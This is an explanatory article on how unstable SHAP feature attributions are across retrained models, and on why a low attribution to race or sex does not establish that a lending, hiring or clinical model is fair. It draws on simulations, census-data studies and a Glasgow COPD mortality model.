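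Other methods are not more stable. On the same tumour data, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable for neural networks. When SHAP values were recomputed for a single network with different background cases, only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks. Permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy when one feature is shuffled, was unstable for 91 per cent of pairs with XGBoost, compared with 41 per cent for SHAP in the same test.

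Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 per cent. Of the 77 datasets, 52 were unstable, or 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 56 to 77 per cent). The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

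One unstable pair among thousands is enough for a dataset to count, so part of the difference between small and large datasets comes from the definition. The unstable pair can also be anywhere in the ranking, so the survey does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of datasets.

The paper calls 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, since 20 models are too few to detect many pairs that are only slightly unstable. But chance can also push pairs over the threshold. The paper calculates that a pair with a true flip rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of appearing unstable, and false alarms become more likely when a dataset has many such pairs. The survey supports the claim that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but it does not establish a precise figure.

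Explanations of single decisions can also change from model to model. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated income features and three others, and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 applicants denied a loan, the main reason for the denial depended on which model produced the explanation. Salary and bonus changed places most often. The simulation makes income unusually easy to divide among similar features, so the figure is not an estimate for real lenders. But the same thing could happen wherever a lender records one quantity in several ways.

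### Averaging over retrained models

One option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues do this with DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over at least 25 models that differ only in their random seeds. The variance of this average is inversely proportional to the number of models. The averages for interchangeable features approach the same value, so DASH treats them as tied, whereas a single model would rank them arbitrarily.

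In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the average flip rate between correlated features was 18.7 per cent for single models and 3.7 per cent when attributions were averaged over 25 models. Resampling the explained cases while keeping one model gave a rate of 18.8 per cent. This is expected, because more precise attributions for one model don't show what another model would have learned.

Whether 25 models are enough depends on how close the features are. To keep the flip rate at or below 5 per cent, the required number is about

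M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

If Δ/σ is 0.5, averaging over 11 models is enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed. The flip rate for these two features was still 30 per cent with averages over 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models for this dataset. If every average used all of them, the result could not have varied.

Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so a ranking needs a rule for when to report a tie. The proposed test divides the difference between two features' averages by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie means that the models trained so far are not enough to tell which feature ranks higher. Training more models might be enough, as it eventually should be for perimeter and area, whose average importances were 0.940 and 0.901.

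The ties can frustrate a lender or scientist who wants to name the most important feature. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the total attribution of a correlated group and stating that the order within it is arbitrary. "Income and debt ratio together are the main factor" is less specific than naming one of them, but more likely to remain true after the next update.

Averaging also changes what is being explained. A bank that uses one fixed model gets the same ranking each time it explains the same cases, and that ranking is faithful and complete for that model. The average over 25 models describes what the training procedure usually produces. The bank's model may rely almost entirely on one of two features that are tied in the average, so debugging it requires its own attributions. The average is better for learning about borrowers or predicting how the next version will behave.

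Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure, because the argument about swapping their roles still applies. If the effects differ enough, their ranking becomes stable. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because two of the paper's simulations with a correlation of 0.9 had flip rates of 48 per cent and zero for the same difference in effects. Both used the standard SHAP software, whose interventional mode is not the conditional version the theorem covers.

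### What this means for audits of proxies

Auditors sometimes use rankings to check whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute. For instance, a postcode may carry information about race and also correlate with income. Caraker and colleagues consider an audit that flags the proxy if it ranks above a correlated feature that raises no such concern. If the two features are about equally important, the audit has about a 50% chance of flagging the proxy in any one trained model. Audits of two models trained separately on the same data with the same procedure then disagree about half the time.

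With three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, the chance of getting all three orders right would be 1 in 8 if the errors are independent.

This result applies only to audits that compare ranks. An auditor who flags any substantial attribution to the postcode would often reach the same conclusion for both models, because the attribution may change only slightly when the postcode drops from third place to fourth. The result also applies only when the auditors examine different trained models. If both examine the model in use with the same method and cases, they will agree on the ranking, though the bank's next model may have a different one. The result does not show whether a proxy's rank, or a low score on the protected attribute itself, is evidence about fairness.

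### Confidence intervals for an average attribution

Even with one fixed model, a mean absolute SHAP value is usually an estimate from a sample of cases. If the attributions are exact and the background data are fixed, its standard error is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by √n, where n is the number of cases in the sample.

This matters most for rare effects. The flag that 2 per cent of applicants have ranks below the common feature, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.0157 against 0.020. The common feature's absolute attribution never varies, so its mean has no sampling error, but the flag's absolute attribution has a standard deviation of 0.054. With 100 cases, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the flag's mean runs from 0.005 to 0.026, and about one sample in seven would contain enough flagged applicants to reverse the order. With 1,000 cases, the interval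 runs from 0.012 to 0.019.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give a method for computing confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute SHAP value in the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which any trained model only approximates. They write that no such method existed before theirs.

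Errors in a trained model shift the average of its absolute SHAP values. As the data grow, this shift generally shrinks more slowly than the usual margin of error around the average, so the interval can stay off-centre however large the dataset is. Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the shift using the differences between the recorded outcomes and the model's predictions, then subtract it.

The absolute value causes a further difficulty because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard theory doesn't work. Many cases may lie exactly there, since a feature can be irrelevant to part of the population. The solution is to replace |φ| with a smooth function:

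|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

The second factor is close to 1 unless the attribution is tiny. With β = 100, an attribution of 0.05 stays practically the same, while one of 0.001 shrinks to 0.0001. If β increases at the right rate as the sample grows, the effect of the smoothing disappears and the difficulty does not return. Squared attributions have no such corner, so the root mean square is easier to handle.

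If a feature is irrelevant to everyone, its estimated variance approaches zero and the usual interval becomes unreliable. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the variance, which makes some intervals wider than necessary.

The method assumes that any mixture of feature values from two different cases could also occur as a real case. The ring violates this assumption, and so does a 20-year-old with 35 years in work. When the assumption fails, interventional SHAP depends on outcomes for people who don't exist, which no amount of data can reveal. Even when it holds, the intervals describe the relationship in the data and not the model that a bank uses, so they cannot replace an examination of that model.

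*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) measures how fragile a trained model's attributions are, without retraining it. It computes how far the SHAP values could move if a few imaginary cases were added to the leaves of a decision tree. The paper compares these intervals with the variation between trees retrained on resampled data, and finds that its method better estimates the importance of uninformative features. The exact calculations are for single trees and have yet to be extended to combinations of many trees.

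### Uncertainty about the direction of an effect

The intervals in *φ-Table* concern direction, not importance. They are for the coefficients of a linear formula that the method fits to the model's predictions using the top-ranked features. The method also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the formula reproduces, and how stable the coefficients are across resamples of the explained cases, on a scale where 1 means no change.

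Three of the five features in its table for California house prices show why the extra columns are useful:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but its interval includes zero and its coefficient changes greatly under resampling. The linear formula does not show that crowded housing clearly lowers or raises the predicted price, though someone who saw only the ranking might assume so.

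In the three-feature loan model, the formula would give income a coefficient of 0.71 and debt, whose effect has no single direction, a coefficient of zero. It would reproduce only half of the variation in the scores, a sign that a straight line doesn't capture everything the model does.

The intervals can be too narrow. In a test on seven datasets with artificial outcomes, they contained the coefficient computed from the full dataset at least 97 per cent of the time on six datasets, but only 75 per cent of the time on the California data. They also treat the trained model and the selected features as fixed. If retraining replaced one of two correlated features with the other, the table would have a different row, and the interval in the original table would not reflect that possibility.

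## Does a low attribution to race or sex show that a model is fair?

A low attribution to race or sex shows, at best, that a model makes little direct use of that feature. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness. Some of these articles treat low importance for a protected attribute as a guarantee that all groups receive favourable decisions equally often. (A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.) Deck and colleagues object that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups, because a model can ignore race and still be unfair, or use race and be fairer as a result.

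### Three definitions of fairness

Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness. Three common ones, applied to a bank's loan decisions, are:

- Demographic parity: the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group (an equal true positive rate). The same is true among people who would default (an equal false positive rate).
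- Calibration: a score means the same thing in each group. For example, 80 per cent of the applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, whichever group they belong to.

These definitions conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would repay. A bank that could foresee every repayment would approve exactly these people. Its decisions would satisfy equalised odds but not demographic parity, because it would approve 80 per cent of A and only 20 per cent of B. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people in A who would repay or approve some in B who would default.

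Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration when a model makes mistakes, as real models do. Suppose the bank approves 90 per cent of future repayers and 20 per cent of future defaulters in both groups. In group A, approved repayers make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the group and approved defaulters 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so 95 per cent of approved applicants repay. In group B the figures are 18 and 16 per cent, so 53 per cent of approved applicants repay. Calibration fails because approved applicants repay at different rates in the two groups.

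Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration generally cannot all hold when the groups' repayment rates differ. Choosing which definition of fairness suits a particular decision is a moral and legal judgement.

### A model that ignores group membership

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a bank's model approves or refuses applicants using one yes-or-no feature, Z, such as living in a certain part of town. Z equals 1 for 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. This makes Z a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute because it is correlated with it. The model gives a score of 1 (approval) if Z = 1 and 0 (refusal) otherwise. The data include group membership, but the model doesn't use it.

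The average score is 0.5. Interventional SHAP gives membership an attribution of zero for everyone, because changing it never changes the score. Z gets +0.5 for each approved applicant and −0.5 for each refused one, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.5 in both groups. A bar chart of these means with separate bars for A and B would show no difference, even though the bank approves 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B.

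Now suppose that Z equals 1 for half of each group. The model and the average score are the same as before, so the attributions for each value of Z don't change. But the bank now approves 50 per cent of both groups, so demographic parity holds. The only difference is how Z is distributed between A and B, which doesn't affect interventional SHAP because the method fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) points out that demographic parity is the only common group metric that an auditor can check without knowing the true outcomes. Even so, an auditor can't check it from the mean absolute attributions alone.

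Averaging Z's signed attributions within each group would reveal the gap, since they average +0.3 in A and −0.3 in B. But anyone who can sort the cases by group can also compare the approval rates directly. The attributions become useful only when several features contribute to the gap, since they can then be used to divide it among those features.

Conditional SHAP behaves differently, because it fills in Z in keeping with what is known about membership:

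| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Interventional: membership | Interventional: Z | Conditional: membership | Conditional: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Z = 1 | 40% | 0 | +0.5 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| A, Z = 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.65 |
| B, Z = 1 | 10% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| B, Z = 0 | 40% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Learning that an applicant belongs to A raises the expected score by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, if Z is not yet known, and changes nothing if Z is already known. The attribution to group membership is the average of 0.3 and 0, which is 0.15, for every member of A, including those whom the bank refuses.

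Conditional SHAP is still not a reliable way to detect proxies. It would give membership zero if Z were equally common in both groups, but otherwise the size of the attribution depends on how many other features carry the same information. If the data contained nine identical copies of Z, membership would come first in only one order out of ten, and its attribution would fall from 0.15 to 0.03, even though the approval rates would still be 80 and 20 per cent. Exact copies are rare in real data, but near-copies are common, so a low conditional attribution isn't reassuring either. A high one doesn't prove direct use, since the model in this example never uses membership.

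### The attributions stay the same when the outcomes change

SHAP values for a model's score depend only on the model and its inputs, so they are the same whether or not the applicants later repay. Equalised odds and calibration do depend on who repays, so SHAP values alone cannot show whether a model satisfies either one.

This can matter a great deal for the bank's model. In one situation, everyone with Z = 1 would repay and nobody else would. In another, half of each group would repay, regardless of Z.

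| | Z predicts repayment perfectly | Z is unrelated to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A and B | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Approval rate among repayers in A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 20% |
| Approval rate among defaulters in A and B | 0% and 0% | 80% and 20% |
| Mean absolute interventional attribution of membership | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute interventional attribution of Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

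If Z predicts repayment perfectly, the model makes no mistakes and equalised odds holds. If Z is unrelated to repayment, the bank turns away 80 per cent of the people in B who would have repaid, but only 20 per cent of those in A. Every applicant's attributions are the same in both cases, so no summary of them can show which case holds. Conditional SHAP doesn't help, since it doesn't use the outcomes either.

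SAGE does use outcomes, because it divides the reduction in a model's error among the features, but it averages over everyone and so doesn't show which group the mistakes affect. If the model is wrong about 10 per cent of all applicants, Z gets a SAGE value of +0.15 (in squared error) whether the mistakes all affect group B or are split equally between the groups.

Comparing error rates by group would answer the question, provided that the recorded outcomes are correct. Past discrimination may be why fewer people in B can repay, and someone who thinks the bank should not pass on the effects of that discrimination may object even to a model that makes no errors.

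### When using a protected attribute is fairer

Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from standardised tests. Some students can afford coaching and a second attempt, so the same test score can mean different things in different groups.

Suppose ability is spread evenly between 50 and 90 points in two equally large groups. The test measures ability correctly in group A but understates it by 10 points in group B. A college wants to admit everyone with an ability of at least 70, which is half of each group. It could use either of two models:

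| | Score taken at face value | 10 points added for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of membership for B | 0 | +5 points |
| Attribution of membership for A | 0 | −5 points |
| Admitted from A | 50% | 50% |
| Admitted from B | 25% | 50% |
| Admitted among qualified members of B | 50% | 100% |

The model that ignores membership rejects half of the qualified applicants from group B, while the model that uses it predicts everyone's ability correctly and satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. An auditor who chose the model with the lower attribution to membership would choose the less fair one.

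Dai and colleagues therefore suggest that zero importance for a protected attribute might even be alarming, because many methods for making models fairer use that attribute explicitly. They also show that an explanation can misdescribe the result of such a correction. In their example, a model accepts members of the majority if a certain feature is above 5, but accepts members of the minority, who make up 27 per cent of the population, only if it is above 6. LIME learned a rule close to the majority's threshold. A member of the minority with a value of 5.5 could wrongly conclude from this rule that the model would accept them.

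The same input can mean different things outside tests too. Deck and colleagues mention hate speech, where the language varies with the group it targets. A detector that cannot account for this may favour the patterns that work for the majority.

Using a protected attribute in this way requires evidence that the measurement is biased and of how large the bias is. If the test in the example were accurate for both groups, adding 10 points would give one group an unearned advantage. The law may also forbid the correction. Datta and colleagues note that United States credit rules prohibit lenders from collecting demographic information in connection with a credit transaction. If race is not among the inputs, a SHAP plot has no bar for it, and the missing bar does not show whether the model treats racial groups equally.

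Many people consider it wrong in principle to judge someone by their race or sex, which is a serious reason to ignore protected attributes. But treating fairness as only a matter of ignoring them involves an assumption about the other features. Deck and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, describe it as the belief that group differences result from personal choices and not from structural injustice.

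### Two tests on census data

The proxy example is artificial, but models that predict income from the Adult census data behave similarly. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained such a model, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the two models made the same prediction for more than 98 per cent of the test cases, and the demographic parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

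Removing all direct use of sex closed about 5 per cent of the gap. The retrained model relied more on marital status and family relationship. Both correlate with sex, and a relationship value such as "husband" practically identifies it.

Another model trained on the same data had a tiny attribution to race but a large racial gap in its predictions. It comes from *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026), which presents a fairness checker for code editors. The tool trains its own neural network on a dataset, then computes SHAP values and fairness metrics for it. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.010 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.891 for years of education. But the parity ratio for race was 0.564, so the model predicted a high income for one racial group only 56 per cent as often as for the other. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional sign of adverse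 impact.

A low mean could hide a large effect on a small group, as with the rare flag on a loan applicant's file. But if the smaller racial group made up 15 per cent of the sample, the formula for the flag would turn a mean of 0.010 into a shift of about 0.04 in the log odds. That changes the odds of a high income by about 4 per cent, which is far too little for direct use of race to explain this ratio. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race influences the predictions through correlated features.

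This is the most plausible explanation, although they didn't test it by removing the suspected proxies. The exact ratio is also uncertain, because the tool divides race into only two groups and the analysis covers 500 people. Part of the gap will reflect income differences that the census recorded, which an accurate model would reproduce. The ratio therefore shows that the model fails demographic parity, but not that it fails equalised odds.

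The paper also reports that 96 per cent of the cases show individual discrimination. This figure is hard to interpret because it is based on how uncertain the average prediction is when the protected attributes vary. Under the paper's formula, this uncertainty is high whenever the network's prediction for a person is uncertain, even if the protected attributes have no effect on that prediction.

### What people conclude from the plots

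Data scientists sometimes infer fairness from a SHAP plot. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 of them at work and surveyed another 197. Everyone examined a model trained on an altered version of the Adult data, using either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to plot directly. One survey participant found the top features in the SHAP plots reasonable and added that the model did not seem to be much affected by ethnicity or gender bias. But the plots did not compare the model's decisions or errors between groups.

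That is one person's answer, and the study didn't measure how common the mistake is. But it found widespread overtrust. In the observed sessions, the researchers had planted six problems, such as wrongly filled-in ages, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. In the survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and fewer than 2 per cent could accurately describe what the scores in the overall importance plot represented. Some expected such tools to check automatically for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool did at the time.

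The plots also helped raise useful doubts. Another participant who used SHAP saw marital status at the top of the ranking and asked whether a lender should really approve married people and refuse single ones, which is the right kind of question to ask about a possible proxy.

A later experiment suggests that having such plots can make people less careful. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners a dataset, a model and questions about both. Those with static explanation plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with no interpretability tool, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem. The questions were general, so the experiment doesn't show how the plots affect judgements of fairness.

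### A clinical team that saw no obvious bias

Burns, Cushing and colleagues (2024), a team in Glasgow, used SHAP plots to look for bias in a model and then measured its performance by group. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes the model, which predicts whether patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition, will die within 12 months. The team developed it from the health records of about 57,500 patients. Specialists review the records of patients who score above a threshold and consider changes to their care, so a patient whom the model misses may lose a chance of better treatment.

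Clinicians and data scientists discussed SHAP plots for the whole cohort and for individual patients. They judged the model's workings biologically plausible and saw no obvious biases. The team then compared the model's performance across ten levels of deprivation, based on patients' postcodes. The model selected patients from affluent areas more often. Its true positive rate was higher for them, meaning that among patients who died within the year, those from deprived areas were less likely to have scored above the threshold. Its false positive rate was also higher for patients from affluent areas, so the model did not satisfy equalised odds.

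Deprivation was not one of the model's inputs, so the plots could not show an attribution for it. The team had left it out because it feared the model would pick up confounding social effects. Burns and colleagues now recommend including every attribute for which a team tests fairness, partly so that the plots show its influence. The plots would then show any direct use of deprivation, but a team would still have to compare the error rates.

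The gap in true positive rates also depended on the threshold. It was marginal at 0.25 and larger at 0.4 and 0.5. SHAP values explain the score before anyone applies a threshold, so the plot is the same whether the gap is small or large. The team tried a training method that balances performance across groups, but it made the model worse overall. They chose the 0.25 threshold instead, which also gave the specialists a manageable number of patients to review.

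The comparison has two limits. More than half of the training data came from the two most deprived tenths of postcodes, so the results for affluent areas are based on fewer patients. The team also couldn't test for differences by ethnicity, because the records listed 82.3 per cent of patients as white, gave no ethnicity for 16.3 per cent, and put 1.4 per cent in all other groups combined.

The SHAP plots did help reveal a fault in an early version of a second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 90 days. A long previous stay appeared to lower the risk, which surprised the clinicians. The data scientists found that they had counted the 90 days from admission instead of discharge, so the model had learned that people who were still in hospital would not be readmitted. Clinicians could recognise this fault because it made a visible feature behave implausibly, but the gap between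 deprived and affluent areas produced no such sign.

### What attributions can expose

Attributions are better suited to finding direct use of a protected attribute, since a single nonzero interventional SHAP value proves it if the computation is exact. In the network where race had a mean absolute attribution of only 0.010, age had 0.690, the second highest of all the features. Age is also a protected attribute, so an auditor who saw this ranking would have good reason to ask whether the network's use of age was lawful and justified, even without knowing anyone's true outcome.

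The usual fairness metrics can also miss a model's direct use of race or sex. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The bank approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Comparing the attributions might reveal this difference, but approval rates alone would not. The same survey concludes that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model is fair. Both points can hold, because a suspicious attribution gives an auditor something to investigate, but finding none leaves the proxies and errors unexamined.

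A low average attribution doesn't even rule out severe direct discrimination against a small minority, because membership of a small group can rank as low as the rare flag did. An auditor should therefore look at the attributions for members of the minority. If the auditor can run the model, it is even simpler to change only the protected attribute in each applicant's record and see whether the score changes.

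Neither check finds proxies, and people have trouble finding them too. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler, 2023) compared models biased through a protected feature with models biased through a proxy. Explanations helped participants notice bias through the protected feature but not through the proxy. With either kind of bias, explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the biased predictions. When the bias came through a proxy, disclosing the model's bias or the proxy's correlation with the protected feature helped participants recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

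Such a disclosure is possible only if someone has already measured the bias or the correlation. A proxy's place in the importance ranking is a poor substitute for that measurement, since it may change when the bank retrains its model. An auditor also cannot assume that the explanations are reliable, because developers can build a discriminatory model whose attributions look harmless.

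## Can attributions explain a disparity that has been measured?

Attributions add up to the model's score, so they can divide a measured disparity among its features. An auditor who measures the gap first knows what the features' contributions must total. Begley and colleagues point out that a developer then gains little by making the attribution to sex look harmless, because the rest of the gap has to appear under other features.

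### From the score to the gap

Every applicant's score is the average prediction plus that applicant's attributions. Take the mean of both sides over group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. If both groups' attributions use the same background data, the average prediction drops out:

mean score in A − mean score in B = Σ [ mean φ(i) in A − mean φ(i) in B ]

The sum runs over the features, and each bracket is one feature's contribution to the gap. In the proxy example, where the bank approves everyone with Z = 1, Z has a mean interventional attribution of +0.3 in A and −0.3 in B. Z therefore contributes 0.6, the whole difference between approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and group membership contributes nothing.

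Conditional SHAP instead splits the same gap equally between membership and Z. Each averages +0.15 in A and −0.15 in B, so each contributes 0.3. The total is still right, but a reader could conclude that half of the gap comes from the model using membership directly, even though the model ignores it.

The identity applies to mean scores. In the proxy example the score is also the decision, but most models return a probability or log odds, and the bank then applies a threshold. Dividing a gap in approval rates among the features therefore requires computing attributions for the yes-or-no decision.

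The gap should also be larger than chance would produce. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard metrics often flag gaps that are essentially noise when subgroups are small. With 50 applicants in each group and a true approval rate of one half in both, the measured rates can differ by nearly 20 percentage points by chance. The formula would divide that difference among the features just as it would a real one.

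### A simulated lender

Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, proposed this decomposition in a 2020 workshop paper. The decomposition applies to demographic parity and needs no labels. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tries it on 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true risk of default doesn't depend on their sex. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, and the simulation then adds errors to the data on women.

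When the simulation understates women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. An error in the labels is harder to trace. When the simulation hides some of the women's defaults, no gap appears, because none of the four features correlates with sex and so the model cannot learn the error. When the model is also given a "brand X purchase score" that does correlate with sex, a gap appears and the decomposition attributes it to that score, although the error is in the labels.

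In another run, the simulation both hides defaults and understates women's job histories. The two errors push women's scores in opposite directions, so the overall gap disappears, but the decomposition still shows two large contributions with opposite signs. Women who don't shop at brand X still get worse credit scores than they should.

The final run adds sex as an input. The purchase score's contribution moves to sex, while job history's stays the same. SHAP's documentation treats this as a way to tell faulty labels from faulty features. It works here because men and women in the simulation default equally often. If their true default rates differed for reasons the other features didn't capture, sex's contribution would include that difference too, and the plot could look the same.

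The simulation is also an easy case. Each tree in the model asks only one question, so the features never interact.

### Gaps in error rates

Begley and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the gap directly. They divide each person's score by the share of people in that person's group and make the result negative for one of the two groups, so that the average over everyone is the demographic parity gap. Each person's multiplier is fixed, so it scales their attributions by the same factor as their score. A feature's result is therefore again its mean attribution in one group minus its mean in the other. For demographic parity, this method gives the same numbers as Lundberg's if both use the same version of SHAP.

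One can also average attributions over only the people with a certain recorded outcome, such as those who repaid. This requires labels, and it splits the gap in true positive rates, rather than approval rates, among the features. In the proxy example, suppose Z predicts repayment perfectly. Every repayer then has Z = 1 and an attribution of +0.5, so Z contributes nothing to the gap among repayers. If Z is unrelated to repayment, it contributes 0.6. We can tell these two situations apart from the averages over repayers, but not from individual attributions.

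Begley and colleagues tested the demographic parity version on the Adult census data. Marital status contributed more than any other feature to the model's accuracy, and it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. They then trained a second network to correct the first one's output. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still contributed towards a gap, but sex and family relationship offset their contributions almost exactly.

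*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) covers three criteria: demographic parity, equalised odds, and sufficiency, which requires predictions to be equally reliable in each group. Only demographic parity can be measured without labels. The framework uses the Shapley formula twice. The first stage treats the two groups as the players and a rate, such as the true positive rate, as the payout. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is the difference between their rates divided by the rate of a random classifier, so this stage restates the ordinary gap. The second stage divides each group's value among the features, and comparing the results shows what each feature contributes to the gap.

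They applied this to a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult data from four features. Among people who really had high incomes, the model recognised men more often than women, by 24 percentage points:

| Feature | Contribution to the gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +22 | 18 to 25 |
| Hours worked per week | +14 | 11 to 17 |
| Years of education | +3 | −2 to 8 |
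| Marital status | −15 | −22 to −8 |
| Total | +24 | 20 to 28 |

Marital status narrows this gap but widened the one that Begley and colleagues measured on the same dataset. The results don't contradict each other, because one gap concerns everybody and the other only high earners, and the models and their features differ too. But neither result establishes a general fact about marital status in these data.

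The sizes of the contributions also depend on the rule for dividing the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley formula. One of them, the Equal Surplus value, assigns each feature the amount it contributes alone plus an equal share of the remainder. It gives age 41 points, compared with 22 under the Shapley formula. Age and working hours widen the gap under all five rules, so the direction of these contributions is more dependable than their size.

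### Comparing whole distributions

Differences in means can miss a disparity entirely. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1, equally often. The score is the first minus the second. One group consists of the people whose two values match, and the other of those whose values differ:

| Group | Feature values | Score | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 |
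|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Matching | (1, 1) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Differing | (1, 0) | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Differing | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In both groups, each feature's attribution is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so the groups' mean scores are equal and each feature contributes zero to the gap between them. But a bank that approves applicants who score above 0.5 would approve half of one group and nobody in the other.

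This disparity comes from how the two features combine, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in linear models generally. Its measure of unfairness includes differences in the spread of the scores as well as in their mean, so correlated features produce cross-terms that can't be assigned to any single feature.

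Mougan and colleagues therefore compare all the attributions at once. Under their definition, a model achieves equal treatment if a person's full list of attributions carries no information about their group. They test this as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for cases that the model was not trained on.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these values, leaving out the attribution of the protected attribute itself.
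3. On new cases, measure the inspector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Without any information about the group, the AUC is 0.5.

The test requires each person's group but not the outcomes. Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity and guarantees it, because if the attributions contain no information about the group, neither does their sum. The reverse is not true, since group differences in the attributions can cancel when summed.

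On simulated data, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation between group membership and a feature the model used. The AUC stayed near 0.5 when the model did not use that feature, while an inspector trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive. On US census data, the inspector could tell racial groups apart better from the attributions than from the predicted incomes. With a linear model, its AUC was 0.74 for the groups labelled White and Other. Education contributed strongly to the differences between racial groups, and working hours contributed less.

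An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. The main experiments use logistic regression, which would fail on the example with matching values because neither attribution reveals the group by itself and a linear formula cannot express whether the two match.

A high AUC doesn't prove unequal treatment in the everyday sense either. A linear model that applies the same weights to everyone fails the test whenever the groups differ on a feature it uses. Mougan and colleagues present blind peer review as a case where equal treatment is the right ideal, but reviewers who judged only quality would fail their test if one country's papers were better on average. The college that adds 10 points to correct a biased test would also fail, although the correction makes its admissions fairer.

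### Finding the decisions that bias changed

A rejected candidate wants to know whether bias changed their own result, which a group gap cannot show. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, compares ways of finding such decisions. The experiment used the Adult data and a logistic regression as a stand-in for a hiring system, with a high predicted income counting as passing the screening. Barach replaced each person's sex, race and age group with reference values meant to represent the privileged group, then computed the score again. The outcome changed in 8.0 per cent of cases. The following table shows how well four signals picked out these cases, with 0.5 again meaning chance:

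| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected features' share of the total absolute attribution | 0.265 |

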